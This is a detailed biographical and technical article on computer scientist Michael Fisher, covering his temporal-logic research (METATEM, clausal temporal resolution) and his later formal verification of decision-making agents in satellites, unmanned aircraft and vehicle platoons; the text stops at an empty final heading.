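# Michael Fisher: from temporal logic to verifying autonomous robots

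## Who is Michael Fisher, and where has he worked?

Michael Fisher is a British computer scientist at the University of Manchester. He works on logic and on mathematical proofs about what programs do. In the later part of his career, he has mostly studied programs that make decisions for robots, aircraft and vehicles. He holds a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies, a long-term research award, and spends part of his time advising the British government on robotics. He is not the physicist Michael E. Fisher (1931–2021).

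From his doctorate onwards, Fisher has asked how anyone can be sure what a program will do. When programs began to take over decisions from people, he also asked why a robot chooses what it does. In *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, a talk in London, Fisher (2019) put this second question under the heading "No Psychiatrists for Robots?" An engineer can, at least in principle, examine a robot's program to find out what choices it had and why it took a particular one. This works only if somebody wrote the reasons into the program in a readable form, and much of Fisher's later research is about how to build machines that meet this condition.

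### Temporal logic, verification and autonomy

Temporal logic is logic with operators for time, such as "next", "always" and "eventually". A statement in it can hold at one moment and fail at another, which suits programs, since they change as they run. Take a lift. Its owner wants it always to be the case that if the lift is moving, the doors are shut. She also wants it always to be the case that if somebody calls the lift, it eventually comes. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", a logician writes:

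□(moving → doors shut)

□(called → ◇ lift arrives)

The second formula, which has one operator inside another, means that whenever there is a call, the lift arrives at that moment or later. It sets no deadline, so a lift that arrives a week after the call still satisfies it. Requiring a faster arrival takes a stricter formula.

Testing the lift will not settle either requirement. A tester who has never seen the doors open between floors may not have watched for long enough. If the lift hasn't arrived after an hour, that does not strictly refute the second formula, because it might still come. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. One way is to write the system's behaviour as a logical formula A and the requirement as a formula R, then prove that A implies R.

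Model checking reaches the same kind of result by automatically searching every state or run of a program or model. Suppose a model of the lift records which of three floors it is at, whether it is moving, whether the doors are open, and which of three call buttons are lit. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 combinations, and a computer can follow every possible step from each one to the next. To check the rule about doors, it looks for a reachable state in which the lift is moving with its doors open. To check the rule about calls, it looks for a loop in which a call is never answered, because an endless run through finitely many states must eventually repeat one. For example, the lift might go back and forth between two floors forever while somebody waits on the third. The model checker gives the engineer that run as a counterexample.

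With ten floors instead of three, the same model has 40,960 combinations, and the number keeps growing at about that rate, so people who use model checking spend a lot of effort keeping their models small. The result also holds only for the model. If a real door sensor can jam and the model doesn't include that possibility, the engineer has proved nothing about what happens when it does.

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without human intervention. In the 2019 talk, Fisher distinguished autonomous systems from automatic and adaptive ones. An automatic system carries out activities that somebody fixed in advance. An adaptive system improves its performance from feedback, usually through tight continuous control. An autonomous system decides using its current beliefs about its situation, and its decisions depend on its internal motivations as well as its surroundings. In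 Fisher's aircraft example, an autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft level and plan a way round obstacles, but a human pilot still decides where to go, when to change the route and what to do in an emergency. Fisher wants to hand the pilot's decisions to a rational agent, a decision-making program with explicit reasons for its choices.

This is also where the "why" question matters in practice. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that people who certify machines as safe often assume a finite list of hazards that can be identified beforehand and won't change over the machine's life. That works in a predictable setting, where engineers can list the decisions the machine will face and code the answers in advance. They can't do this in an uncertain setting, so he argued that they have to verify the machine's decision-making process.

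In the 2019 talk, Fisher also split trustworthiness into reliability (the robot works predictably) and what he called "beneficiality" (the robot is trying to help people and not to harm them). He expected formal verification to help most with beneficiality, because it exposes what the system intends. This benefit is less obvious than one to reliability, and it depends on the machine having intentions that an engineer can read.

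### From Manchester to Liverpool and back

The dates below come mostly from the career history on Fisher's old University of Liverpool page.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | University of Manchester | BSc (Hons), Mathematics and Computer Science |
| 1984 | University of Manchester | MSc, Systems Design |
| 1987 | University of Manchester | PhD, Computer Science |
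| 1986–1993 | University of Manchester | Research Associate |
| April 1993–2000 | Manchester Metropolitan University | Principal Lecturer; Reader from 1995; Professor of Logic and Computation from 1997 |
| January 2001–about 2020 | University of Liverpool | Professor of Computer Science |
| About 2020 onwards | University of Manchester | Professor of Computer Science |

His doctoral thesis was *Temporal Logics for Abstract Semantics*, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Michael D. Fisher* lists Howard Barringer as his adviser. Fisher and Barringer also worked with Dov Gabbay and others to develop METATEM, a framework for running temporal logic as a program. As a research associate, Fisher relied on project funding from the Alvey programme (Britain's 1980s initiative in advanced computing), the Science and Engineering Research Council, and Esprit, the European Community's programme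 for information technology.

At Manchester Metropolitan, a separate university in the same city, Fisher went from principal lecturer to professor in four years. At Liverpool he headed the Logic and Computation research group and later directed the multidisciplinary Centre for Autonomous Systems Technology. His work turned towards machines there, well before he left. In *Michael Fisher*, a profile from his Liverpool years, he still put logic at the centre of his research, but the recent contributions he picked out included evidence for certifying unmanned aircraft, control of autonomous satellites and the verification of robot swarms.

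Fisher therefore returned to Manchester after about 27 years away, probably in 2020. He gave his affiliation as Liverpool in November 2019 and as Manchester in September 2021. The University of Manchester dates his honorary professorship at Liverpool from 2020 to 2023, and universities give that sort of post to people who have just left. Clare Dixon, who has worked with him on temporal logic for many years, moved between the same two departments. In *Clare Dixon*, she gives June 2020 as the end of her Liverpool professorship.

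Other colleagues went elsewhere. Fisher leads the Autonomy and Verification Network, which began as a laboratory at Liverpool. Its members turned it into a network across universities so that they could keep working together, and it now extends to Nottingham, Aberdeen, and Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist who has worked with Fisher on verifying agents, leads the Manchester group.

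### The Academy chair

Fisher was still at Liverpool when he took up a Chair in Emerging Technologies, on Responsible Autonomous Systems, in March 2019. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering gave chairs to nine engineers in that round, with ten years of support each and a little over £20 million in total.

According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *About the scheme*, a Chair in Emerging Technologies covers employment and research costs for up to ten years, and the holder's university should not expect duties that do not support the research. Fisher's chair runs to 2029. The University of Liverpool's *Professor Michael Fisher awarded prestigious Chair in Emerging Technologies* puts his share at £1.3 million, or £130,000 a year over ten years, well under the average of about £2.2 million for the nine awards.

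When it announced the chairs, the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that Fisher's techniques would prove that such a machine always chooses the safest and most ethical course. A proof alone can't establish that, because it only shows that a program meets a written requirement. People can still disagree about whether the requirement captures what is safest or most ethical. Fisher was more cautious that year, saying that if the system is built appropriately and formally verified, "we can have much greater confidence".

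Fisher is a Fellow of BCS, the British professional body for computing, and of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Holding the chair does not also make him a Fellow of the Academy. Fellows of the Academy have the letters FREng after their names, and the Academy's 2019 list printed them for Judith Driscoll and Barry Lennox but not for Fisher. The Academy did not print them for him in 2026 either.

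### Present posts

According to his current Manchester home page, *Michael Fisher*, Fisher is on a 40% secondment to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which he advises on robotics and autonomous systems. Older biographies name a different department. In an earlier version of *Michael Fisher*, he was on "partial secondment" to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and his subject was AI and robotics.

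The new name comes from a reorganisation in July 2026, when the government broke up the science department, added science and innovation to the business department and renamed it, as the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. That may be why the description of Fisher's job no longer mentions "AI", though he may simply have reworded it.

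Fisher describes himself as a previous co-chair of the technical committee on the verification of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineering body. The earlier page listed him as chair of a committee on sustainable robotics at BSI, the British standards body. He no longer lists that post, but he is still involved in work at both organisations on fail-safe design, which keeps a machine safe when something goes wrong. He is Senior Associate Editor of the journal *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, whose editorial board he joined in 2005.

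### CRADLE and the 2026 award

Fisher is academic lead of CRADLE, the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments. The University of Manchester launched it in May 2023 with Jacobs, an American engineering company. Marsh (2023) reported in *The University of Manchester launches new robotics research centre* that the university, the company and a public research council would provide £8.75 million over five years, and that contributions in kind would bring the total to £10 million. The industrial partner is now Amentum, formerly Jacobs.

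The centre develops robots for places such as nuclear sites under decommissioning, space, and ageing bridges, railways and water networks. Its work covers mechatronics (combining mechanics, electronics and control), software, and how communities and regulators will deal with the robots. The plan included 12 PhD students. Leading the centre seems to suit Fisher's interest in verification, because these industries are heavily regulated and regulators want evidence before a machine starts making decisions near nuclear waste.

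CRADLE is also half of the story behind his most recent prize. On 23 September 2026 the Academy gave its Colin Campbell Mitchell Award to a team of six. As the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Robotics and AI team transforming hazardous industries win prestigious Royal Academy award* reported, the winners came from three organisations:

- Rob Buckingham and Kirsty Hewitson, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority
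- James Kell and Duncan Steel, of Amentum
- Michael Fisher and Barry Lennox, of the University of Manchester

The other half is RAICo, the Robotics and AI Collaboration, which Hewitson directs. It brings the Atomic Energy Authority and the university together with the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, AWE Nuclear Security Technologies and Sellafield Ltd, which runs the large nuclear site in north-west England. The team won for a way of working it calls "Robotics Technology for Industry Exploitation". Research on robots for hazardous places has often stalled before industry used it, so the six set up a collaboration between researchers and companies to get it into service. Robots now do some jobs that used to put people in danger. The team also used digital twins, computer models of real equipment or sites, for training and for planning operations.

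The Royal Academy of Engineering, which gave the work its *Colin Campbell Mitchell Award*, credits it with estimated savings of around £20 million for Sellafield and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, and with a projected future value of £500 million. The projection deserves much less weight because it depends on wider adoption that has yet to happen. Both figures describe what a team achieved by deploying robots, and neither isolates the contribution of Fisher's verification research. The award also covers only work done within the previous four years, which excludes nearly everything he did in temporal logic.

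## What did he contribute to temporal logic?

Programmers usually write a program separately from the description of what it should do, so the program may not match the description. Fisher's early research tried to avoid this by running the description itself, which is then called an executable specification. In the University of Liverpool's *Research Highlights*, he described the aim as software that is "correct by construction". He also invented a way for computers to prove statements in temporal logic, which breaks formulas into rules much like those in his executable specifications.

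### Reading the future as a command

The idea behind the executable work came from Dov Gabbay, a logician in London. Gabbay noticed that a statement about the future can be read in two ways. "The gate will open at nine" is a prediction if a passenger says it. If the person with the key says it, it is closer to an instruction. A program can only check the past, because the past has already happened, but it can make statements about the future come true. Gabbay therefore wrote programs as rules of this form:

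(condition on the past) ⇒ (present and future to be made true)

He also proved that any formula of propositional temporal logic, the version without variables for individual objects, can be rewritten as a set of such rules. Using only these rules therefore doesn't limit what a programmer can express in that logic.

Fisher (1996), in *An introduction to executable temporal logics*, traced the approach to USF, a small language that Gabbay designed in 1987. Howard Barringer, Fisher's doctoral adviser, had spent the early 1980s using temporal logic to specify parallel programs. According to Havelund, in *Howard Barringer*, the METATEM framework grew out of Barringer's collaboration with Gabbay between 1986 and 1994. Graham Gough, one of Barringer's master's students, had written a program in 1984 that decided whether formulas about the past and future were valid. Fisher wrote a prototype METATEM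 interpreter at Manchester in 1988, and Richard Owens wrote prototypes at Imperial College the following year. All five co-wrote the paper that introduced the framework, *METATEM* (Barringer, Fisher and colleagues, 1989). The credit is hard to divide precisely, but the founding idea was Gabbay's, and Fisher did much of the work to make it run.

### Two queues at an airport

Suppose an airport has two immigration queues, and a METATEM program decides which queue to take the next passenger from. Let m1 mean "take from queue 1", m2 "take from queue 2", and b "queue 1 is longer". With ○ for "at the next moment", the whole program is:

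□(m1 ∨ m2)

□¬(m1 ∧ m2)

□(b ⇒ ○m1)

So the program must always take from one queue or the other, and never from both at once. Whenever queue 1 is longer, it must take from queue 1 at the next moment. The program controls m1 and m2. The environment, which here means the arriving passengers, controls b, and the program can only read it. One possible run starts like this:

| Moment | b | What the rules require | What the program does |
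| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | true | either queue | takes from queue 2 |
| 1 | true | queue 1, because b was true at moment 0 | takes from queue 1 |
| 2 | false | queue 1, because b was true at moment 1 | takes from queue 1 |
| 3 | false | either queue | takes from queue 2 |

At moment 2 the program still takes from queue 1, although it is no longer the longer queue, because the third rule uses the queue lengths from one moment earlier. At moments 0 and 3 the rules leave the choice open, so a different run could choose differently.

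In logic, a model of a formula is a situation that makes it true. In temporal logic, that situation is a sequence of moments, with every symbol marked true or false at each one. The table is the beginning of a model of the three rules. METATEM starts with a formula and builds such a sequence one moment at a time, which is what Fisher meant when he wrote that executing a formula corresponds to building a model for it. A model checker instead takes the possible sequences and checks whether a formula holds in them.

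### Why "eventually" is hard

The three rules are not fair to queue 2, because the program may take from queue 1 every time if b is never true. Suppose an official adds □◇m2, which means that at every moment, queue 2 gets a turn then or later. The program must now keep returning to queue 2, but it has no deadline for doing so.

METATEM keeps its outstanding promises in a separate queue and tries the oldest first, but it may postpone one forever. The first implementation, written in Prolog, guarded against this by keeping much or all of its history and comparing each new state with the old ones to detect loops (Fisher 2002, *Implementing Temporal Logics*). Later versions usually left this check out. A choice can also turn out to block a promise. The interpreter then has to go back and choose again, which is a problem if an officer has already acted on the first choice by letting the passenger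 through.

If the environment keeps b true, the third rule forces the program to take from queue 1 forever, so no program can meet the requirement for queue 2.

Wooldridge (1994), in *Fisher – Concurrent METATEM*, wrote that METATEM's procedure is provably correct, meaning that an agent will satisfy its specification if that is possible. The proof covered only programs without outside events, so it did not apply to cases like the airport. *Programming in logic without logic programming* (2016) disputes the claim even for programs without outside events. It argues that METATEM can build only "reactive" models, roughly those in which the program acts because some rule's condition has already come true. If that is right, METATEM cannot meet a specification that requires it to act early to prevent a condition from arising. This may not matter much in practice, because most control programs are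 supposed to react, but it does undercut the general guarantee.

### Several programs at once

In 1991 Fisher and Barringer described Concurrent METATEM, in which several METATEM programs run together, each at its own pace, and broadcast messages to one another. As *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* explains, each program has an engine, which runs its rules, and an interface, which defines how it interacts with the others. At the airport, one program could count the people in each queue and broadcast b, and another could admit the passengers. The second program still couldn't control b, but b would now come from a program with its own specification.

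AI researchers were starting to call such programs agents. Wooldridge compared the language with AGENT0 and PLACA, two earlier agent languages that came with a logic but did not really execute it, whereas a Concurrent METATEM program was written in logic that the computer executed. Wooldridge worked with Fisher at Manchester Metropolitan and had written papers with him about the language, so he was not a neutral judge, but the distinction is real.

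The first C++ implementation was slow. Adam Kellett, one of Fisher's doctoral students, then compiled each program into a linked pair of automata (simple state machines), one for internal computation and one for interacting with its environment. Fisher and others later gave the agents beliefs, limits on how much they could reason, and a way to decide which promise to attempt first. These additions brought agents written in the language, by then called MAGENTA, close to the rational agents whose decisions Fisher would later verify.

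### Proof by contradiction

Running a specification produces one behaviour that the rules allow, so an engineer who wants to know what holds in every behaviour needs a proof. Fisher published a new proof method for temporal logic in 1991. *Clausal Temporal Resolution* (Fisher, Dixon and Peim, 2001) contains the first full proof that the method is complete, meaning that it finds a contradiction whenever there is one.

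Resolution was already a standard technique for ordinary logic. To prove a statement, a computer assumes the opposite, breaks everything into small clauses, and combines them until it reaches a contradiction. From "A or l" and "B or not l" it concludes "A or B", because l cannot be both true and false. This is harder in temporal logic, because l might be true today and false tomorrow.

Fisher's solution was to translate every formula into a normal form with only three kinds of clause. Fisher gave these examples:

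| Kind of clause | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | start ⇒ sad | sad at the first moment |
| Step | (sad ∧ ¬rich) ⇒ ○sad | anyone sad and not rich is sad at the next moment |
| Sometime | sad ⇒ ◇happy | anyone sad is eventually happy |

"Always" disappears in the translation. Take the statement that a lottery winner will be rich at every moment from the next one on. The translator invents a new symbol x and writes four step clauses:

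lottery-win ⇒ ○rich

lottery-win ⇒ ○x

x ⇒ ○rich

x ⇒ ○x

Once x is true, both x and "rich" are true from then on. Fisher and colleagues showed that the translation produces at most eleven times as many clauses as the length of the formula, plus one, so the number of clauses grows only linearly with the formula's length.

Step resolution applies ordinary resolution within a single moment. If payday ⇒ ○(¬sad ∨ rich) is also a clause, a prover can combine it with the step clause in the table, cancel "sad" against "¬sad", and get (sad ∧ ¬rich ∧ payday) ⇒ ○rich.

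This is not enough to deal with "eventually". Consider three statements that cannot all be true:

1. start ⇒ p (p holds at the start)
2. p ⇒ ○p (whenever p holds, p holds next)
3. start ⇒ ◇¬p (eventually p does not hold)

Someone working forwards finds that p holds at moments 1, 2, 3 and so on. No single moment contradicts clause 3, because "not p" could always come later. To derive the contradiction, the prover has to establish that p will hold forever. It does this by searching for a loop, a set of step clauses that keeps triggering itself. Clause 2 is a loop on its own. If p holds now, p holds next, so clause 2 applies again, and p holds at every later moment.

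Temporal resolution combines the loop with the promise in clause 3. If "not p" has to happen at some point, then the loop must not start before it does. So at each moment until then, p must be false. At the first moment, either "not p" has already happened or p must be false to keep the loop from starting, and these come to the same thing:

4. start ⇒ ¬p (from 2 and 3)
5. start ⇒ false (from 1 and 4)

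That is the contradiction, and the refutation is finished.

### Clare Dixon and the search for loops

Most loops are harder to spot. In another example from Fisher and colleagues, a leads to b and p at the next moment, while b leads to a and p. Neither clause leads back to itself, but together they keep p true forever. A prover may have to merge several step clauses before such a pattern appears, and twenty can be merged in more than a million ways. The simplest search builds every combination and discards those that do not guarantee p at the next moment. It then repeatedly discards any that can lead outside the remaining set. Any combinations left at the end form a loop.

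In her doctoral thesis, *Strategies for Temporal Resolution*, finished at the University of Manchester in December 1995, Clare Dixon introduced a breadth-first search that aims to build only the combinations a loop needs. The worst case is as bad as before, but the average case is better. Without an improvement like this, the resolution method would have been of little practical use.

After a degree at Hull in 1986, Dixon taught mathematics for a couple of years in a rural secondary school abroad, then worked for two years as a software engineer before taking a master's degree at Manchester. Fisher's *Teaching* page at the University of Liverpool lists her first among his doctoral students. She worked at Manchester Metropolitan from 1995 to 2000 and joined Liverpool in 2001, the same year as Fisher. She is now a professor at Manchester, where she also works on verifying robots. The University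 of Manchester lists her as leader of its Autonomy and Verification research group, the role given above for Louise Dennis; they may have held it at different times.

Dixon's search went into a prover called Clatter, which lost time passing problems to a separate program for ordinary resolution. Ullrich Hustadt then wrote TRP, which turned most of the work, including the loop search, into ordinary resolution problems. Boris Konev rewrote it in C++ as TRP++. In 2002 Fisher judged that TRP++ performed very well against its rivals, though it was his own group's tool. Better evidence comes from *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012), which built on TRP++ to find which parts of a contradictory specification cause the contradiction, and still used Dixon's loop search.

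Fisher's students also extended the method to branching time, where a moment can have several possible futures, and to logics that combine time with knowledge. Dixon (2021) looked back on this research in *Theorem Proving Using Clausal Resolution* and described it as the work of many researchers. That seems right, because Fisher started it but its practical success owes a lot to Dixon, Hustadt and Konev.

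### From propositions to objects

Propositional temporal logic has no way to say that every passenger who joins a queue eventually leaves it, unless somebody lists the passengers in advance. First-order temporal logic adds variables for objects:

□∀x(joins(x) ⇒ ◇leaves(x))

No program can list all the valid formulas of full first-order temporal logic, even with unlimited time, so it has no complete proof method.

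In 2000 Ian Hodkinson and colleagues found a useful part of the logic that avoids this problem, called the monodic fragment. In this fragment, any part of a formula that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The formula about passengers is monodic because the only free variable in "eventually leaves(x)" is x. "Everyone who owes somebody money eventually pays them" is not monodic, since "eventually pays(x, y)" has two free variables. A monodic formula can therefore describe how a single object changes over time, but not how a relation between two objects changes.

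In *Monodic Temporal Resolution* (2006), Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev adapted clausal resolution to this fragment and proved the resulting method complete. But adding either equality (a way to say that x and y are the same object) or function symbols to the fragment makes a complete method impossible again.

### What it cost, and who used it

Even in propositional temporal logic, it is hard to decide whether a formula can be true. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Fisher and his colleagues calculated a still higher worst-case bound for their own method, around 2 to the power (2²ⁿ⁺¹ + 4n) for n symbols. That is about a trillion for two symbols and 2¹⁴⁰ for three. Real problems fall far below these figures,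 and resolution provers have competed well in tests, but a rival method by Pierre Wolper has a much lower theoretical bound.

Martín Abadi and Zohar Manna avoided some of the computation needed for execution by restricting the language. In their TEMPLOG, no rule may conclude that something will "eventually" happen, so a program never has to bring about an event at some unspecified later time. This restriction gave them a complete and fairly efficient procedure. METATEM's designers allowed such rules and accepted that some programs would run slowly or, in the first-order case, might fail to find a model.

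Industry does not seem to have adopted METATEM as a working language. In 1994 Wooldridge knew only of prototypes of the concurrent version. Two years later Fisher called many executable temporal languages "still experimental", though people were starting to try them on user interfaces, process control and social modelling. In 2002 he still described his group's tools for execution and proof as "generally prototypes".

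METATEM's ideas have been used more widely than the language itself. Havelund, who worked with Barringer at NASA, credits the experience with METATEM as a source for Eagle and RuleR, two systems that check a running program's events against a specification. *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) reports using the same past-to-future rules in a newer system, telingo. Unlike METATEM, telingo can also reason by default, for instance by assuming that a flight is on time unless something indicates otherwise.

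Fisher acknowledged in 2002 that model checking was the most popular use of temporal logic. By then he was starting to use model checking himself, on programs written as agents.

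## How did he come to verify the decisions of robots and aircraft?

Model checking required less of programmers than METATEM had, because they could write an agent in a more conventional language and use temporal logic only to state the requirement.

Fisher began this work at Liverpool with Rafael Bordini, Willem Visser and Michael Wooldridge, with whom Fisher had earlier worked on METATEM. Visser had helped create Java PathFinder, a NASA model checker that works directly on Java programs, so nobody has to build a separate model first. The four published *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* in 2006. On the University of Liverpool site, Fisher describes the result as one of the first systems for formally verifying agents. Working on harder examples led to a better checker, which he then took to engineers building satellites, aircraft and robots.

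### Louise Dennis and the agent checker

Louise Dennis led much of the work on the better checker. She came to it from automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that gets computers to find proofs. She and Berndt Farwer designed Gwendolen, a language for writing agents that people can verify. She was also first author of the 2012 paper on checking agent languages, which she wrote with Fisher, Bordini and Matt Webster. Their model checker is called Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF.

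In AJPF, the agent runs inside an interpreter written in Java, which runs on Java PathFinder. Whenever the run could continue in more than one way, PathFinder saves the current state, follows one branch, then goes back and follows the others. AJPF can also look up what the agent believes, wants and intends, so an engineer can write requirements about these as well as about actions. It checks the code that the agent will use in operation, which matters to a regulator because a proof about a model doesn't show that the real program matches the model.

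Fisher calls AJPF the first viable tool of its kind, and still the leading one. He helped build it, and other groups had checkers for two rival agent languages, GOAL and Brahms, so his ranking is partisan. Dennis's share of the credit is easier to establish, because she is first author of most of the papers on the method. When Fisher presented it at a workshop in 2015, one of his slides included the line "Ask Louise for details". Both later moved to Manchester, and in 2023 they published a book on the approach with Cambridge University Press.

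### A small agent on top

Most of this work uses a hybrid agent architecture, in which a small rational agent takes the high-level decisions and other software handles sensing and control. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, described one for satellites that fly in formation. Suppose a fuel line bursts on one of a satellite's thrusters:

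1. Sensors send a stream of numbers, including the fuel pressure, to the feedback controllers that keep the satellite on its path.
2. A translating program, the abstraction engine, reads the same stream. When the pressure drops far enough, it gives the agent a single belief: this thruster is broken.
3. The agent finds a plan that fits the belief, which is to switch the thruster to its second fuel line.
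4. The abstraction engine turns that decision into instructions for the valves.

The agent never handles the pressure readings. It is a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms are metaphors for parts of the program. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer also writes the agent's plans. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new belief), a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a list of things to do.

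Engineers had often combined decisions and control in one structure, a hybrid automaton, whose states contain the equations of motion. Such a structure is hard to take apart, so a model checker must check it all at once, and the search becomes unmanageable as the decisions get more complicated. Fisher and his colleagues left the controllers to specialists in control engineering, who have their own mathematics for them, and verified the decision-making part, which replaces the pilot.

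### Every combination of beliefs

To check the agent, the team removes everything underneath it. They read the abstraction engine's code to find which beliefs it can send. Then, each time the agent acts, the model checker tries every combination of the beliefs under study, including those in which the action failed. Ten independent yes-or-no beliefs would give 1,024 combinations each time.

This changes what the team can prove. An engineer would like to establish □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The team instead establishes □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". One of their simpler examples is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for somebody buried in rubble. The requirement is that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty:

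□(B can leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area empty))

AJPF proved this, but the proof does not guarantee that the robot will find anybody. To prove that it would, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays still. The proof therefore does not cover someone who crawls from an unsearched square into a searched one.

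For the same reason, the method does not catch faulty perception. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the agent has no belief about a pedestrian, and its decision to drive on may satisfy every property proved about it. Fisher acknowledged this in his 2015 slides, where he described the method as verifying not what a system does but "what it tries to do and why". In the paper with Dennis, he defends the method by arguing that nobody can model the real world completely. Engineers who try bury their assumptions deep in the model, where its users may never find them, whereas his method puts them in the statement of the theorem. A regulator might prefer a short list of stated assumptions to hidden ones, but reply that someone still has to show that they are true.

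The satellite study also gives a good idea of the cost. The three results below come from the same agent on a laptop:

| What the checker established | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no thruster failures, and if planning and carrying out the plan succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, when one thruster may break but the agent can always fix it | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
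| When any of three thrusters may break, and if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes |

The team wanted to extend the second result to all three thrusters, but the search grew too large to finish in a reasonable time. Model checking still found cases that earlier tests, in simulation and on physical test satellites, had missed. In one, a thruster that the agent had just repaired broke again. The team wrote extra plans to deal with these cases.

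### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In 2014 Fisher's group published a more ambitious example, an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft from one airport to another. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote twenty-three properties that the agent should satisfy. Some came from Britain's Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good sense that people expect of a pilot but the rules leave out.

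Three of the rules are about collisions. One requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and the third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. All three became the same formula:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B emergency avoid)

Under the formula, whenever the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase of flight. The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues considered it adequate because a separate route planner works out the turn once that phase begins, but the proof did not cover the planner. The formula also sets no deadline, which matters more for an oncoming aircraft than for a lift.

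Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of people, vehicles or structures. To check it, the team built a second model with real distances, in which a single aircraft approached head-on. The checker varied the range of the agent's sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the agent obeyed the rule every time. The team then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator, using the longest sensor range. The two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the model, but the gap shrank to 820 feet in the simulator. The first proof was correct for the model, but the model had allowed the aircraft to change direction instantly, which no real aircraft can do. With a realistic rate of turn, the smallest gap in the model fell to 929 feet, and the agent still obeyed the rule.

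The best argument for the method in this study is that it found a bug that flight simulation had missed. The agent requested its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the old reading at only two, so it could hold two different fuel levels and approve a route based on the wrong one. Simulation had not revealed this because the team always gave the aircraft plenty of fuel. AJPF found the fault in under six minutes, after exploring 28 states. After the team corrected it, AJPF took almost two hours and 365 states to confirm that the property held.

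Fisher, Webster and Clare Dixon also used formal verification on a robotic assistant for the home. In *Research*, Webster lists several papers on it, including *"The Fridge Door is Open"* (2014), which won a best-paper award.

### Vehicles in convoy

Together, these projects had shown that AJPF was slow and could not deal with deadlines. Fisher worked on both problems in the Verifiable Autonomy project, supported by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. He led it with Sandor Veres, a control engineer at Sheffield, and Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They wanted to verify properties that involve time and probability, work out which ethical and legal requirements were worth verifying, and deal with machines that learn.

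Five members of the project studied platoons, in which a person drives the front vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen spot to widen its gap from about 5 metres to about 17, and then agrees. The joining driver changes lane by hand. The computer then takes over the speed, and takes over the steering once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front. The team checked, among other properties, that a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane.

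Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, reported that AJPF needed around 12 hours to verify a single vehicle's agent. Checking a whole platoon that way was infeasible, so they divided the problem. They used AJPF to check each agent's beliefs and decisions, without timing. They checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, on a simplified platoon of one leader and three followers whose agents had no beliefs. Uppaal took less than three seconds per property. They used it to show, for example, that a completed joining manoeuvre takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given the engineers' estimates for each step. They also proved that the two sets of results combine into a result about the whole system. This is a neat solution, but they built the Uppaal model by hand, which again raises the question of whether a model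 matches the program.

The team also wanted procedures for keeping the platoon safe when messages between vehicles arrive late, and for breaking it up if the delay continues. They had to leave both out because AJPF could not verify any property once they were added. So the agent they verified had no plan for a failing radio link, which is one of the first things a safety engineer would ask about.

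Fisher had anticipated this problem. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked him whether 100,000 logical rules would be easier to understand than a network with 100,000 nodes. In the interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said he thought high-level rules stay "relatively transparent" as their number grows, but he accepted that methods of proof "do not scale so well". The agent therefore has to be as small as possible. He hoped that a logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100.

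In the same interview, he expected the agent on top to become more complex as people asked more of their machines, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it small. He proposed leaving planning to the lower layers and having the agent choose between the plans they produce. This keeps the proof manageable, but it also means that a verified agent can only be as good as the options an unverified planner gives it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) reached a similarly modest conclusion, that full formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems but proofs can supply some of the evidence. It added that learning would probably be a particular difficulty for both testing and proof.

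Recent designs still use a small agent and the same checker. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical places, AJPF checks a BDI agent that serves as the robot's safety function. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also puts the executive decisions in a BDI agent, with Gwendolen and AJPF as its example. AJPF runs before the robot sets off, so its slowness delays the engineers but not the robot.

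### A ranked list of harms

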